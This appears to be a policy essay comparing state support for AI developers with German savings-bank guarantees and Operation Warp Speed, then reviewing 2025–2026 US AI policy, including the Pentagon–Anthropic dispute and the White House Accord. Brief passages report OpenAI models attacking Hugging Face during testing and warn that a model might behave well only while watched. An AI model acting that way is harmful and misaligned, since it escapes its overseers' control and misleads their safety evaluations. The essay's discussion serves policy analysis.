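Competition makes a bank's charter less valuable, because banks that bid for deposits pay more for them and earn less profit. State backing makes the charter more valuable by lowering the bank's borrowing costs. The argument that a lead helps an AI developer be safer is similar, though the motives differ a little. A developer uses its lead to work on safety, while a bank takes fewer risks because it is afraid of losing its charter. The bank is more like the labs in Gan's model, which slow down when they have more to lose in a catastrophe.

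But the same guarantee also removes lenders' reason to charge a risky bank more. Without it, lenders who could see that the bank was gambling, and who stood to lose €20 of every €100 if it failed, would want at least €2.20 more in interest. That is more than the extra €1 the gamble earns, so the bank would choose safe loans at any level of profit. A guarantee can therefore make a bank more careful or less, and we need evidence to tell which.

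Some American evidence supports the idea that charter value makes banks more careful. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that growing competition had cut banks' charter values, so they took more risk and held less capital. This was his explanation for why federal deposit insurance ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s after working well for most of its fifty years. *Banks with something to lose*, a study of American banks from 1986 to 1994, found that those with high franchise value held more capital and took less risk. But good managers could make a bank both profitable and careful, so neither pattern proves that profits cause caution.

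### How the guarantees ended

Germany had 452 savings banks in the main association, with combined assets of more than €1 trillion. The banks belonged to local governments and had a legal duty to give households and local firms easy access to credit. Each had its own territory and did not compete with the others. The owners had to keep each bank supplied with the funds it needed (*Anstaltslast*) and pay its debts if it could not (*Gewährträgerhaftung*). The same guarantees covered the Landesbanken, large regional banks that the savings banks partly owned and that borrowed and lent internationally.

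Private banks complained that the guarantees gave public banks an unfair advantage. In May 2001 the European Commission proposed changes to bring the system into line with EU rules on state aid, and Germany accepted them in July. The European Commission's *EU Agree Plan Ending State Aid to Public Banks* (2002) gives the terms. The owners remained responsible for all debts agreed by 18 July 2001, and for debts agreed in the next four years if these fell due by the end of 2015. Debts agreed after 18 July 2005 had no guarantee.

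Mario Monti, the competition commissioner, wanted a "level playing field" in financial services, according to Agence Europe's *Monti welcomes formal acceptance by Germany of abolition of state aid*. His reason matters for the research because governments usually change bank guarantees during a crisis, when banks' risks are changing anyway. Here the pressure came from outside, in a fairly calm period, and had nothing to do with bank losses.

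### What the savings banks did

Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2012), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, used the loss of the guarantee as a natural experiment. They attribute the loss to a court ruling, but the Commission's account describes a negotiated settlement. The savings banks' association gave them the financial accounts of 87,702 business customers from 1996 to 2006. They scored each customer with a standard formula, the Z-score, which combines measures such as profits, sales and net worth. A higher score means the customer is less likely to go bankrupt.

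After 2001 the average customer's score was 7.7 per cent higher, allowing for local conditions, which means customers were safer. The average loan was about €102,000 (17.5 per cent) smaller, yet customers paid 0.88 percentage points more in interest. Another working-paper version, *The impact of public guarantees on bank risk taking*, has nearly the same figures for customers and loans but shows a rise in interest of only 0.46 points, so the interest estimate is less certain.

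Two details fit moral hazard well. The average score rose by 0.29 at savings banks that had lent to riskier customers under the guarantee, compared with 0.08 at the safer ones. The banks also became choosier about new customers, whose scores rose by 0.49, compared with 0.13 for existing ones. Local governments still owned the banks, and the banks still had a duty to provide credit, so neither factor can easily explain the change.

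The guarantee let the savings banks borrow cheaply, and they used at least some of the money to lend to riskier firms on easier terms. This was roughly the easy credit their sponsors had asked for. Some small firms presumably suffered when the guarantee ended.

Gropp and colleagues then compared the savings banks with 877 other German banks that the change did not directly affect. They measured how far each bank was from insolvency by adding its average return to its capital ratio and dividing the sum by how much its returns varied. The table gives the averages on a logarithmic scale, where higher values mean safer banks.

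| | 1995–2000 | 2001–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Savings banks, distance from insolvency | 3.18 | 3.68 |
| Other banks, distance from insolvency | 4.26 | 3.62 |
| Savings banks, variation in returns | 0.23% | 0.16% |
| Other banks, variation in returns | 0.14% | 0.29% |

The savings banks had been much closer to insolvency than the other banks, and after they lost the guarantee the two groups were about level. But more than half of the relative change came from the other banks getting riskier. Germany's recession in 2002 and 2003 may have hurt those banks more than the savings banks. They may also have picked up some of the borrowers the savings banks turned away. If so, the banking system as a whole became less safe than the savings banks' figures suggest.

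It is less clear that lenders forced the savings banks to become more careful. In the twelve weeks after the July 2001 announcement, the average extra interest that savings banks' bonds paid over government bonds rose from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points, while the figure for other banks' bonds hardly moved. Gropp and colleagues see this as lenders reacting to a higher risk of default. But the old guarantee still covered these bonds, because they had been issued before the announcement. The savings banks had also become more careful by 2003, when they could still issue guaranteed debt for another two years.

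A better explanation may be that managers were looking ahead. The average loan ran for four to five years, so many loans made in late 2001 would still be on the books when the banks' new borrowing lost its guarantee. If so, managers responded more to the support they expected in the future than to the support they had at the time.

### Studies that found more risk after the guarantee

Körner and Schnabel (2013) studied the same event in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* and found the charter value effect. They conclude that German savings banks took more risk after losing the guarantee. In their account, the Landesbanken had to pay more to borrow and passed some of the cost on to the savings banks through the public banking network. This lowered the savings banks' charter values, which gave them less reason to be careful.

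Körner and Schnabel's account would predict riskier customers in regions where rating agencies had downgraded the Landesbank more severely, but Gropp and colleagues found that savings banks there had safer ones. The detailed customer records are strong evidence about business lending, but they cover only part of what a bank does.

The Landesbanken themselves did become riskier. Steffen, Fischer and colleagues (2016) found in *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* that these banks lent to riskier borrowers after 2001, especially the banks that expected to lose the most franchise value. The Landesbanken also took on much more off-balance-sheet exposure to asset-backed commercial paper, a kind of short-term debt.

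The results may have differed because the savings banks depended less on the guarantee. They got most of their money from local depositors, whom deposit insurance still protected, and faced no other savings bank in their territory, so they could lose the guarantee and still have a good business. The Landesbanken borrowed in wholesale markets, where the guarantee had been a large part of their advantage. A sponsor may therefore make a firm more reckless by withdrawing support the firm depends on. The four-year transition also gave the Landesbanken time to raise guaranteed money and gamble with it.

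### The competitors of guaranteed banks

*Banks without Parachutes*, by Hakenes and Schnabel, explains how a guarantee also affects banks that do not have one. A protected bank can borrow cheaply, so it expands and competes harder for deposits. Its rivals' margins shrink, so they have less to lose by failing and take more risk. In theory, a guarantee can make the protected bank take more or less risk, but it always makes the unprotected banks riskier.

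*Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies* (Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel, 2010) tested this using 2003 data on more than 5,000 banks in 30 rich countries. It used credit ratings to estimate each bank's chance of a state rescue, and treated publicly owned banks as certain to be rescued. For each bank, it added up competitors' market shares, weighted by these probabilities. The average was 61 per cent, so most banks were competing mainly with protected ones.

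In the main estimate, when this protected share rises by 10 percentage points, a bank's problem loans rise by 0.56 per cent of its assets, about a fifth of the 2.8 per cent average. Other versions of the calculation give increases of between about 0.2 and 0.5 per cent. The bank's interest margin also falls by 0.19 to 0.34 percentage points, from an average of 2.7 per cent, which fits the explanation that competitors take more risk because their margins shrink.

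In a footnote, Gropp and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that protected banks may poach their competitors' best customers. This would leave the competitors with worse loans even if they had not chosen to take more risk. The data also cover only one year, so they can show that banks with protected competitors are riskier, but not what happens when a guarantee begins or ends. If guarantees lead competitors to take more risk, the other German banks should have become safer when Germany's guarantee ended, but they became riskier. The recession may have hidden the effect, or lenders may still have expected the state to step in. Gropp and colleagues warn that an expected rescue can distort competition as much as a written guarantee.

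The effect of protection on a bank depended on who owned it. A private bank that was certain of rescue had fewer problem loans than an unprotected one, by about 0.8 per cent of its assets, while a publicly owned bank that was certain of rescue had more, by about 1.7 per cent. This is probably because private owners care more about keeping their future profits. The result is encouraging for the argument that state backing buys time for safety, since most AI developers are private companies.

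### A developer that expects a rescue

Charter value helps a sponsor only if the firm would lose its future profits by failing. In the first row of the earlier table, the bank chooses safe loans because it expects to lose €1.80 in future profits if it gambles. If it thought the state was more than 61 per cent likely to rescue it and let it carry on, the expected loss would fall below the €0.70 gain from gambling, and it would gamble. Similarly, government funding works like charter value for an AI developer only if the developer expects to lose it after a serious accident, rather than have its contracts renewed.

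Guaranteeing one developer's debts would also let it pay more for chips and staff and charge its customers less. If rivals behaved like the unprotected banks, they would cut corners as their margins shrank, much as rivals do in Jensen and colleagues' model. Hellmann and colleagues' preferred remedy was a cap on the interest banks could pay depositors, which protects every bank's margins by limiting competition. A common limit on the pace of AI development would resemble that cap more than a subsidy for the leader would.

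Banking is a poor guide to the worst AI risks. When a bank fails, its creditors, its insurer or the state lose an amount of money that can be estimated beforehand, and lenders can charge interest to cover it. An AI catastrophe could hurt people who never lent the developer anything and have no way to charge it for the risk. Charter value does not include their losses either, so the bank in the table would make the same choice whether its failure cost other people €10 or €10,000.

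A rescue would also be worthless after a large enough catastrophe, because the state could not repair the damage. Expecting a rescue should therefore make a developer careless mainly about smaller accidents, such as a stolen model or a cyberattack. Without a guarantee, lenders could charge for the risk of some of these accidents, though one that seems minor may also be a sign of something worse.

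The savings banks also differ from a leading AI developer in size. The average savings bank had only €1.8 billion in assets, which Gropp and colleagues consider an advantage for their study, because lenders might still expect the state to rescue a very large bank even without a legal guarantee. A country's only leading AI developer would be in the position of that very large bank. Its government could write a contract that ended after a serious accident, but the developer might reasonably doubt that the government would enforce it if that meant handing first place to a foreign rival. The threat would be more believable if a second domestic developer were close behind and could take over the work, but then the front-runner would have a smaller lead and so less time for safety work.

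## Operation Warp Speed and the vaccine front-runners

In 2020, through Operation Warp Speed, the US government paid drug companies to do expensive work on Covid-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. This exposed it to a much narrower kind of loss than the guarantor of a bank's debts faces. A separate agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decided whether the public could have the vaccines. Americans began getting the first authorised vaccine on 14 December 2020, less than a year after scientists had sequenced the virus. The programme is the best evidence that state money can speed up development without lowering a safety standard, although the standard held partly because officials and companies defended it against the White House.

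The Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020, aiming for 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, described how officials chose which vaccines to fund in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). A vaccine needed promising early data, a good chance of entering a large trial between July and November 2020, and a manufacturing process that could produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

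Officials started with almost 50 contenders, according to *Politics, science and remarkable race for a coronavirus vaccine* (2020), a *New York Times* article reprinted in *Deccan Herald*. They chose three types of vaccine and backed two companies for each, in case one failed. Moderna and Pfizer, which worked with the German firm BioNTech, used messenger RNA, a molecule that tells human cells to make one of the virus's proteins. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson used a harmless virus to carry similar instructions. Novavax and Sanofi, which worked with GSK, used the protein itself. Only the protein method had already produced a licensed vaccine.

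### Paying for commercial risk

Companies usually test a vaccine in three phases. Phase 1 gives it to fewer than 100 volunteers to check basic safety, phase 2 to as many as several hundred, and phase 3 to thousands. Companies normally review the results of one phase before starting the next, and leave most large-scale manufacturing until the end. Two companies told GAO that they do this partly to limit their financial risk, because each phase is expensive and a failure in one wastes any money already spent on the next. Some of the waiting therefore protects the company's money rather than its volunteers, and a government can remove that part by paying.

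| Step | Usual practice | Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a trial at 100 sites | Up to six months | A week or two |
| Reviewing phase 2 results before phase 3 | Six months at one company | Three weeks at the same company |
| Large-scale manufacturing | Mostly after the trials | During the trials |
| Following volunteers after the last dose | At least six months, for a full licence | Two months for half of them, for emergency use |

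The estimate for trial sites comes from Moncef Slaoui, the programme's scientific head, whom Kohout quoted in George Washington University's news service. Only the measure in the last row shortened the time in which a side effect could appear.

Companies don't normally build factories before a vaccine passes its trial, because the vaccine may fail. Suppose a factory and its first doses cost $600 million and take six months, and the vaccine has a 60 per cent chance of passing. If the company starts during the trial instead of waiting for the result, it can deliver six months sooner, but it has a 40 per cent chance of wasting $600 million, an average loss of $240 million. Delivering six months sooner may not be worth that much to the company, but it is worth far more to a government in a pandemic.

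The government can pay the $600 million itself, whether or not the vaccine works, or it can sign an advance purchase, which is a promise to buy the doses if the vaccine passes. If the chance of success is 60 per cent, the company needs a promise of at least $1 billion to recover $600 million on average. The government's average spending is $600 million either way. But under an advance purchase, the company loses its own money if the vaccine fails, so it has more reason to drop a bad one early. Only a company that could survive that loss can accept an advance purchase.

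Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, accepted more than $1 billion from the government to develop and produce its vaccine and another $1.5 billion to supply it, as Julie Steenhuysen reported for Reuters. Pfizer, which had revenues of nearly $52 billion a year, turned down development money. But it signed a purchase contract in July 2020, under which the government would pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorised or licensed the vaccine.

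In the racing model, a reward for whoever finishes first makes competitors less careful. But under Warp Speed, the government ordered doses from several companies, so a company that came second could still sell its vaccine and had less to gain from cutting corners.

Money was only part of the reason for the speed. Scientists had worked on messenger RNA for years, and high infection rates meant that trials soon had enough cases to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers. According to GAO, at least half of the companies also saved time by starting human trials before finishing certain animal studies, relying on data from similar vaccines or running the studies alongside the trials. One company chose a dose likely to work without taking the time to find the lowest effective one. But all six gathered initial safety data from a small group before starting large trials.

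### The argument over two months of follow-up

The FDA can authorise a vaccine for emergency use before it grants a full licence. By law it must first find that the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) lists what companies would need to meet that standard, including clear evidence from at least one well-designed phase 3 trial. The agency also asked for a median follow-up of two months, meaning at least half the volunteers were two months past their last dose.

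Krause and Gruber (2020), two of the agency's vaccine officials, explained the choice of two months in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Side effects that a vaccine could plausibly cause generally start within six weeks, so two months leaves time to notice and study them. It is also the shortest period that could give some confidence that protection would last. Two months was already a compromise between caution and urgency, since a full licence generally requires six months of safety data and the World Health Organization's draft rules for emergency use asked for three months of data on effectiveness.

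It also made authorisation before the presidential election on 3 November very unlikely, and President Trump had repeatedly promised a vaccine by then. In August 2022 the Democratic-led House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published an account of what followed, based on internal messages and an interview with Stephen Hahn, who had run the FDA. The agency had told companies about the two months while they were designing their trials that summer. In September it sent the formal guidance to the health department and the White House for approval, and officials objected to the two months. On 23 September Mark Meadows, the president's chief of staff, reportedly told Hahn that the White House would not approve the guidance. That evening Trump publicly called it "a political move".

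Hahn refused to change the guidance. He thought scientists should decide its content, and that any change would reach the press and make people trust the vaccines less. On 6 October the FDA put the two-month requirement in an appendix to briefing papers for its outside advisers, without asking the White House for permission. Meadows called later that day to say the formal guidance was approved.

Local 10's *Panel details pressure campaign for unproven COVID treatment* (2022) puts the delay to the guidance at more than three weeks, starting in mid-September. The delay was 15 days if counted from 21 September, when FDA staff sent the draft to a senior health department official. In KUNC's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020), two administration officials said that nobody had blocked the guidance and that it had simply gone through review. Trump's public attack on the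 guidance makes that hard to believe. The companies already knew what the FDA wanted, so the delay probably did them little harm.

The requirement did cause some delay. Pfizer learned on 8 November that its vaccine worked and applied for authorisation on 20 November, once it had the two months of safety data. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December, nine days after Britain. More than a thousand Americans a day were dying of Covid-19 by then, so even 12 days mattered. Krause and Gruber argued that a shorter follow-up could have destroyed the scientific credibility of any authorisation, and the vaccine would not have saved lives if people had refused it.

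### Who held the standard and why they could

The FDA had two advantages in the dispute. No company could sell a vaccine without its authorisation, and it had told the companies months earlier what evidence it wanted, so any retreat from that standard would have been obvious. Its conduct that August shows how much these advantages mattered. Shortly before the Republican convention, after Trump accused it of stalling, the agency authorised blood plasma from recovered patients as a Covid-19 treatment. Scientists at the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, had warned that the evidence was too weak. Hahn greatly overstated the benefits at a press conference and soon apologised.

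The separation between the funder and the regulator was also weaker than it looked. The FDA is part of the health department, which helped run Warp Speed, and Peter Marks, the FDA's top vaccine regulator, had thought up the programme. The guidance was not legally binding, and the president could dismiss Hahn. On 11 December Trump publicly demanded that Hahn release the vaccines at once, and press reports said Meadows threatened Hahn's job if the FDA did not act that day. By then the agency had decided to authorise Pfizer's vaccine, after its outside advisers met publicly the day before. Hahn later said the government should seriously consider making the FDA independent of the health department.

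The companies strengthened the FDA's position. On 8 September nine chief executives, including those of every company developing a Warp Speed vaccine, promised to apply for approval or emergency use only after a phase 3 trial that met regulators' requirements had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective (Merck, *Biopharma Leaders Unite to Stand with Science*, 2020). The pledge was the idea of Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, who said that Trump's attacks on the FDA had worried him. The week before the pledge, seven drug company heads had written an open letter about political considerations (Dyer, *BMJ*, 2020).

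The pledge meant that no company had to fear that a competitor would apply early with weaker evidence. It was easy to check, because an application would soon become public. It also committed the companies to little beyond what the FDA already required, so it is not good evidence that competitors will restrain themselves where no regulator exists. The pledge mattered mainly as a warning to the White House, since pressing the FDA to lower its standard would achieve nothing if no company applied.

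The government had protected these companies from most lawsuits over vaccine injuries, and the savings-bank evidence might lead one to expect less care as a result. But a company with many other products could still lose a great deal if doctors and patients stopped trusting it. Bourla seems to have thought this way in late October, when he pushed back Pfizer's schedule because he feared an early result would not convince the FDA.

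### Moderna gives up first place

Warp Speed's scientists were sometimes more cautious than the companies. Fierce Biotech, citing Reuters, reported that Moderna had sought a lower threshold for showing its vaccine worked and resisted the government's request to monitor volunteers' oxygen levels for signs of dangerous complications.

On 25 August Slaoui, who had once served on Moderna's board, phoned its chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, and told him the company had to slow its phase 3 trial because too few volunteers were Black or Hispanic, the groups Covid-19 was hitting hardest. Contractors had quickly filled much of the trial with white volunteers, and by mid-September only about 7 per cent were Black, compared with 13 per cent of the population. CNN (2020) also reported that the independent board monitoring the trials might demand more volunteers if the companies did not recruit enough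 from minority groups.

Bancel called it the hardest decision he had made that year, because it would probably put Pfizer in first place. He told CNBC that he would rather have a more diverse trial and "take one extra week", according to Reuters. Moderna's shares fell 7 per cent that morning and closed about 3.5 per cent down.

The delay was longer than a week. In early September Moderna had 21,411 of its planned 30,000 volunteers, up from 17,000 a week earlier, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Vaccine developer Moderna may slow COVID trials to add at-risk minorities*. At that rate it would have finished recruiting in mid-September. It finished on 22 October, with members of minority groups making up 37 per cent of volunteers, according to KFF Health News' *Moderna Recruits 30,000 Volunteers To Max Out Final-Stage Vaccine Trial* (2020). That is a delay of about five weeks, or about three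 if Moderna would otherwise have finished at the end of September. Slaoui's request may not explain all of it, because recruiting usually gets harder towards the end.

The slower recruitment delayed Moderna less than these figures suggest. Moderna got its main result a week after Pfizer and was authorised on 18 December, also a week after Pfizer, whose trial was designed to finish sooner in any case. Pfizer had a similar recruitment problem but more money to deal with it, and Pink Sheet's *Pfizer COVID-19 Vaccine Trial Diversity Slips As Enrollment Rises, Unlike Moderna* suggests that Pfizer did not fully solve it.

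Moderna's *Diseases don't discriminate, neither should clinical research* presents the slowdown as a sign of the company's commitment to diversity, but the phone call suggests that the government, which paid for the trial, deserves much of the credit. A front-runner gave up weeks to get better evidence because the government asked it to, and its purchase contract meant that it could come second without losing its main customer. Slaoui was still pressing the point a month later, when his first question at a trial site in Cincinnati was whether its volunteers were diverse, according to Rainforest Journalism Fund (2020).

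Two other companies with Warp Speed money stopped their trials entirely. AstraZeneca paused on 6 September after a volunteer in Britain developed a serious neurological illness. British regulators let the trial there restart within a week, but the FDA kept the American trial closed until 23 October, almost seven weeks after the pause began. Johnson & Johnson paused on 12 October because of an unexplained illness in one volunteer, and got clearance to resume 11 days later. Both companies stopped because trial rules required them to investigate, not because they had a comfortable lead, and outside experts and regulators had a say in when they could start again.

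### What the programme bought

By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines, according to GAO. About $8.8 billion of that went through flexible agreements whose terms officials could negotiate project by project. By January 2021 two vaccines, each about 95 per cent effective, had emergency authorisation, and three of the other four candidates were in phase 3 trials. A third vaccine was authorised later.

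By the end of January, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the programme's target of 300 million. Few plants could fill and seal vials, and one factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week. The government gave 18 supply contracts priority over other orders, much as Groves had done for the bomb. Government money could remove the financial reasons for waiting, but it couldn't quickly provide more trained staff or spare factories.

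The backing did not widen the front-runner's lead either. Pfizer, one of the world's biggest drug companies, finished first without federal development money. Federal money and scientists helped Moderna, whose largest trial before the pandemic had about 250 patients, finish a week later. This was a success in a pandemic, because the country needed more than one vaccine, but it does much less to support the argument for giving one AI developer a long lead.

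The vaccines had some rare side effects that the trials had not measured. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 11.1 cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine. At that rate, a trial that gave 20,000 people two doses each would produce fewer than one case on average. Finding these reactions would have taken a much larger trial rather than longer follow-up, since more than 70 per cent of them came within 15 minutes.

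### How a vaccine differs from an AI model

Warp Speed could separate commercial risk from safety risk because untested doses do no harm in storage, and if a vaccine failed, the government could throw them away and lose only money. An AI developer that builds a model before finishing its safety tests may already be in danger, since its staff use the new model inside the company. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during testing, before release. The nearest equivalent to Warp Speed's early manufacturing would be paying for data centres, or compensating a company for revenue lost while a finished model sits unused. Paying for a faster training run would be closer to paying a drug company to skip phase 1.

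The vaccine test was also unusually clear. In Moderna's trial, 95 volunteers had caught Covid-19 by the first analysis, 90 in the placebo group and 5 in the vaccine group. All 11 severe cases were in the placebo group. Regulators knew from experience how soon side effects tend to appear. Nobody knows how long testers would have to watch an AI model to be sure that it wasn't deceiving them, and a model might behave well only while it is being watched, so a sponsor can't safely rely on such a test.

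Even with a good test, someone needs the power to block a product that fails. The FDA could keep Pfizer's vaccine off the market, but no American agency has the same power over AI models, and most testing arrangements depend on companies' cooperation. Amodei's proposal to let the government block dangerous models would come closer to the FDA's power. The events of 2020 suggest that an agency with this power would need more independence than the FDA had, because the White House tried to change the FDA's standard within months of the money going out.

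The government also had no foreign rival it needed to beat. Russia approved a vaccine in August 2020, before any phase 3 trial, and the US did not lower its standard to catch up. When Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine first, Meadows summoned Hahn to his office, but vaccinating British people did not make Americans worse off, so enmity, in the racing model's terms, was close to zero. Officials who believe that China must not reach superintelligence first would find it much harder to accept a two-month wait, even from a regulator they trusted.

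## What the American and Chinese governments asked of the developers they backed

In 2025 and 2026, the American and Chinese governments made many demands of AI developers, including military tools without usage limits, politically neutral answers, sales abroad, the use of Chinese-made chips and, late in the period, some safety checks. Most of these demands had little to do with AI safety, but several took up developers' time. Under Operation Warp Speed, by contrast, the American government asked companies only for a vaccine that passed its trial.

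### What Washington offered in 2025

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised developers faster permits for data centres, federal land to build them on and lighter regulation. The plan's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, gives the reason: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". By that measure, having many successful American companies is as good as having one with a large lead.

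The plan recommended federal research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on controlling AI systems, and it assigned CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks. But a developer could receive everything the plan offered without doing any of this safety work itself.

The plan's firmest condition was that agencies buy language models only from developers whose systems were "free from top-down ideological bias", and Trump signed an order to that effect the same day. The best argument for this condition is that officials will rely on these models for facts, so a model that gives distorted facts to suit its developer's politics is a bad product. Meeting the condition takes a developer some training and testing time and does not reduce the dangers that worry safety researchers.

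Little of this backing favoured a single company. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts went to four competitors. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy applies AI to scientific research. Long (2025) reported in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* that 24 companies, including Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, sent people to the mission's first official meeting.

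In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. California had just passed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The administration argued that companies could not compete with China under fifty different sets of rules. A single national rule would suit the safety argument better than fifty state ones, but Congress had not passed one, so challenging the state laws favoured speed.

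### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's defence contract led to a public fight with the Pentagon. The company's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the Pentagon to include a right to "any lawful use" in its AI contracts within 180 days. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon might compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry, or label it a supply-chain risk, a label normally kept for suppliers that a foreign enemy could use for sabotage.

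Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. He also said that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make such weapons more reliable and that the Pentagon had not accepted. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label.

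Within hours OpenAI had a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. OpenAI tightened the wording on surveillance a few days later, after critics called it too loose.

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that Congress and elected officials set the legal limits on surveillance and force, and a supplier that adds its own limits gains a veto over military operations that no voter gave it. Commanders also need to know that a tool will not refuse an order during a battle. This is a good reason to end the contract and buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to treat an American company as a possible saboteur.

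Anthropic sued in two courts in March. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended the government's measures on 26 March, finding that the government had probably punished the company for publicly criticising it. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation, made under a separate procurement law, while it considered the case. The judges gave less weight to one company's financial losses than to the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war. The rulings let Anthropic keep working for civilian agencies but shut it out of Pentagon contracts.

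The contract was a small loss. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, which in February was running at about $14 billion a year. The label was a bigger threat, because many of Anthropic's business customers also sell to the Pentagon. Even so, Anthropic kept its position, and by September Karpf was describing it as the winner of the race.

Only one of Anthropic's two limits, the one on weapons, was about whether its models worked safely, and neither slowed its research. But the Pentagon had taken business away from a company that said its model was not ready for a task, and other developers will have noticed that they can lose business by saying so. The demand pushed toward faster military use and gave the leading developer a reason to understate its doubts.

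### Thirty days of testing before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, which officials used to set up government testing of new models. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a framework under which companies may submit advanced models up to 30 days before public release. The White House reviewed the framework with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early August. CAISI had already agreed to evaluate early versions of models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

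This was a mild demand for safety, because companies could decline. The White House also chose not to publish the framework, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, and its threshold is classified. There are decent reasons for secrecy, since publishing a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons would show attackers what to look for, and developers could train their models to pass it. But publicity protected the FDA's standard in 2020, and a secret standard lacks that protection. If officials quietly relaxed the AI threshold, hardly anyone outside the government and a few companies could object.

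Thirty days is a third of the three-month lead that Raschka measured over the best open-weight model. A developer probably loses less than that, because it can prepare its launch during the review. It can also keep training its next model, so its research need not slow.

The reported security rules for submitted models could change that. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes models held in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employees' access. If the limits cover the developer's own researchers, the review would work like Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research, but would last about twice as long. The limits are meant to protect secrets, but they might then slow the race more than the tests do.

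The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models. That exempts the Chinese models that most worry Washington, though a voluntary American test probably could not have covered them. Some American companies that release open weights fear that customers may prefer closed models that the government has vetted.

### The White House Accord

By September the heads of several AI companies were asking for some kind of slowdown. Trump responded on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he vowed in the morning not to "stifle" the technology, then met the companies' leaders at the White House later that day and announced what he called a "morally binding" compact. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that he supported building data centres quickly despite local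 objections.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump ordered agencies to use in place of AI. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes its four parts. Companies should have internal controls that track dangerous capabilities, such as skill in biology, check a model's alignment and block cyberattacks. They should put a dedicated team in charge of these controls, appoint an outside auditor to verify them, and form an independent board committee to oversee the work and read the auditor's reports. Deutscher notes that the top labs already had many such controls, and that OpenAI's had failed to contain the model behind the Hugging Face attack.

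The Accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan does not expect it to slow the race. It mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Dates were added on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and one of his deputies is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic. The commitments in the table come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the right-hand column is a judgement about each one's effect.

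| Deadline | What each company agreed to | Could it hold back a model? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety-monitoring team | Only if the company gives the team that power |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | No, and the auditor has no date for finishing |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | No |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Yes, if the company writes them that way |
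| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold an independent board review | Yes, if the committee chooses to |

Every "yes" in the table depends on the company itself. Each firm also picks its own auditor, the arrangement Karpf feared when he compared evaluators to Enron's accountants. Unlike the vaccine makers' 2020 pledge, the Accord has no regulator behind it.

The best defence of the Accord is its speed and coverage. Congress had passed nothing, and federal agencies had few people able to write technical rules in a month. Six rivals accepted the same controls on the same dates, so none of them falls behind the others by hiring an auditor. The Accord could also become the draft of a law, and Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". If Sacks's view prevails, the companies will have given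 up almost none of their lead. The government's demand pushed each company toward safety only as far as it was already willing to go.

### Two dozen champions and thirty-three consortia

*Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* (Stan, 2026) relays a mid-November *Wall Street Journal* report that the administration would name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was to unveil the list, which aimed to help American firms win foreign customers from Chinese ones. Anthropic was to be included even though Trump had told agencies to drop it nine months earlier.

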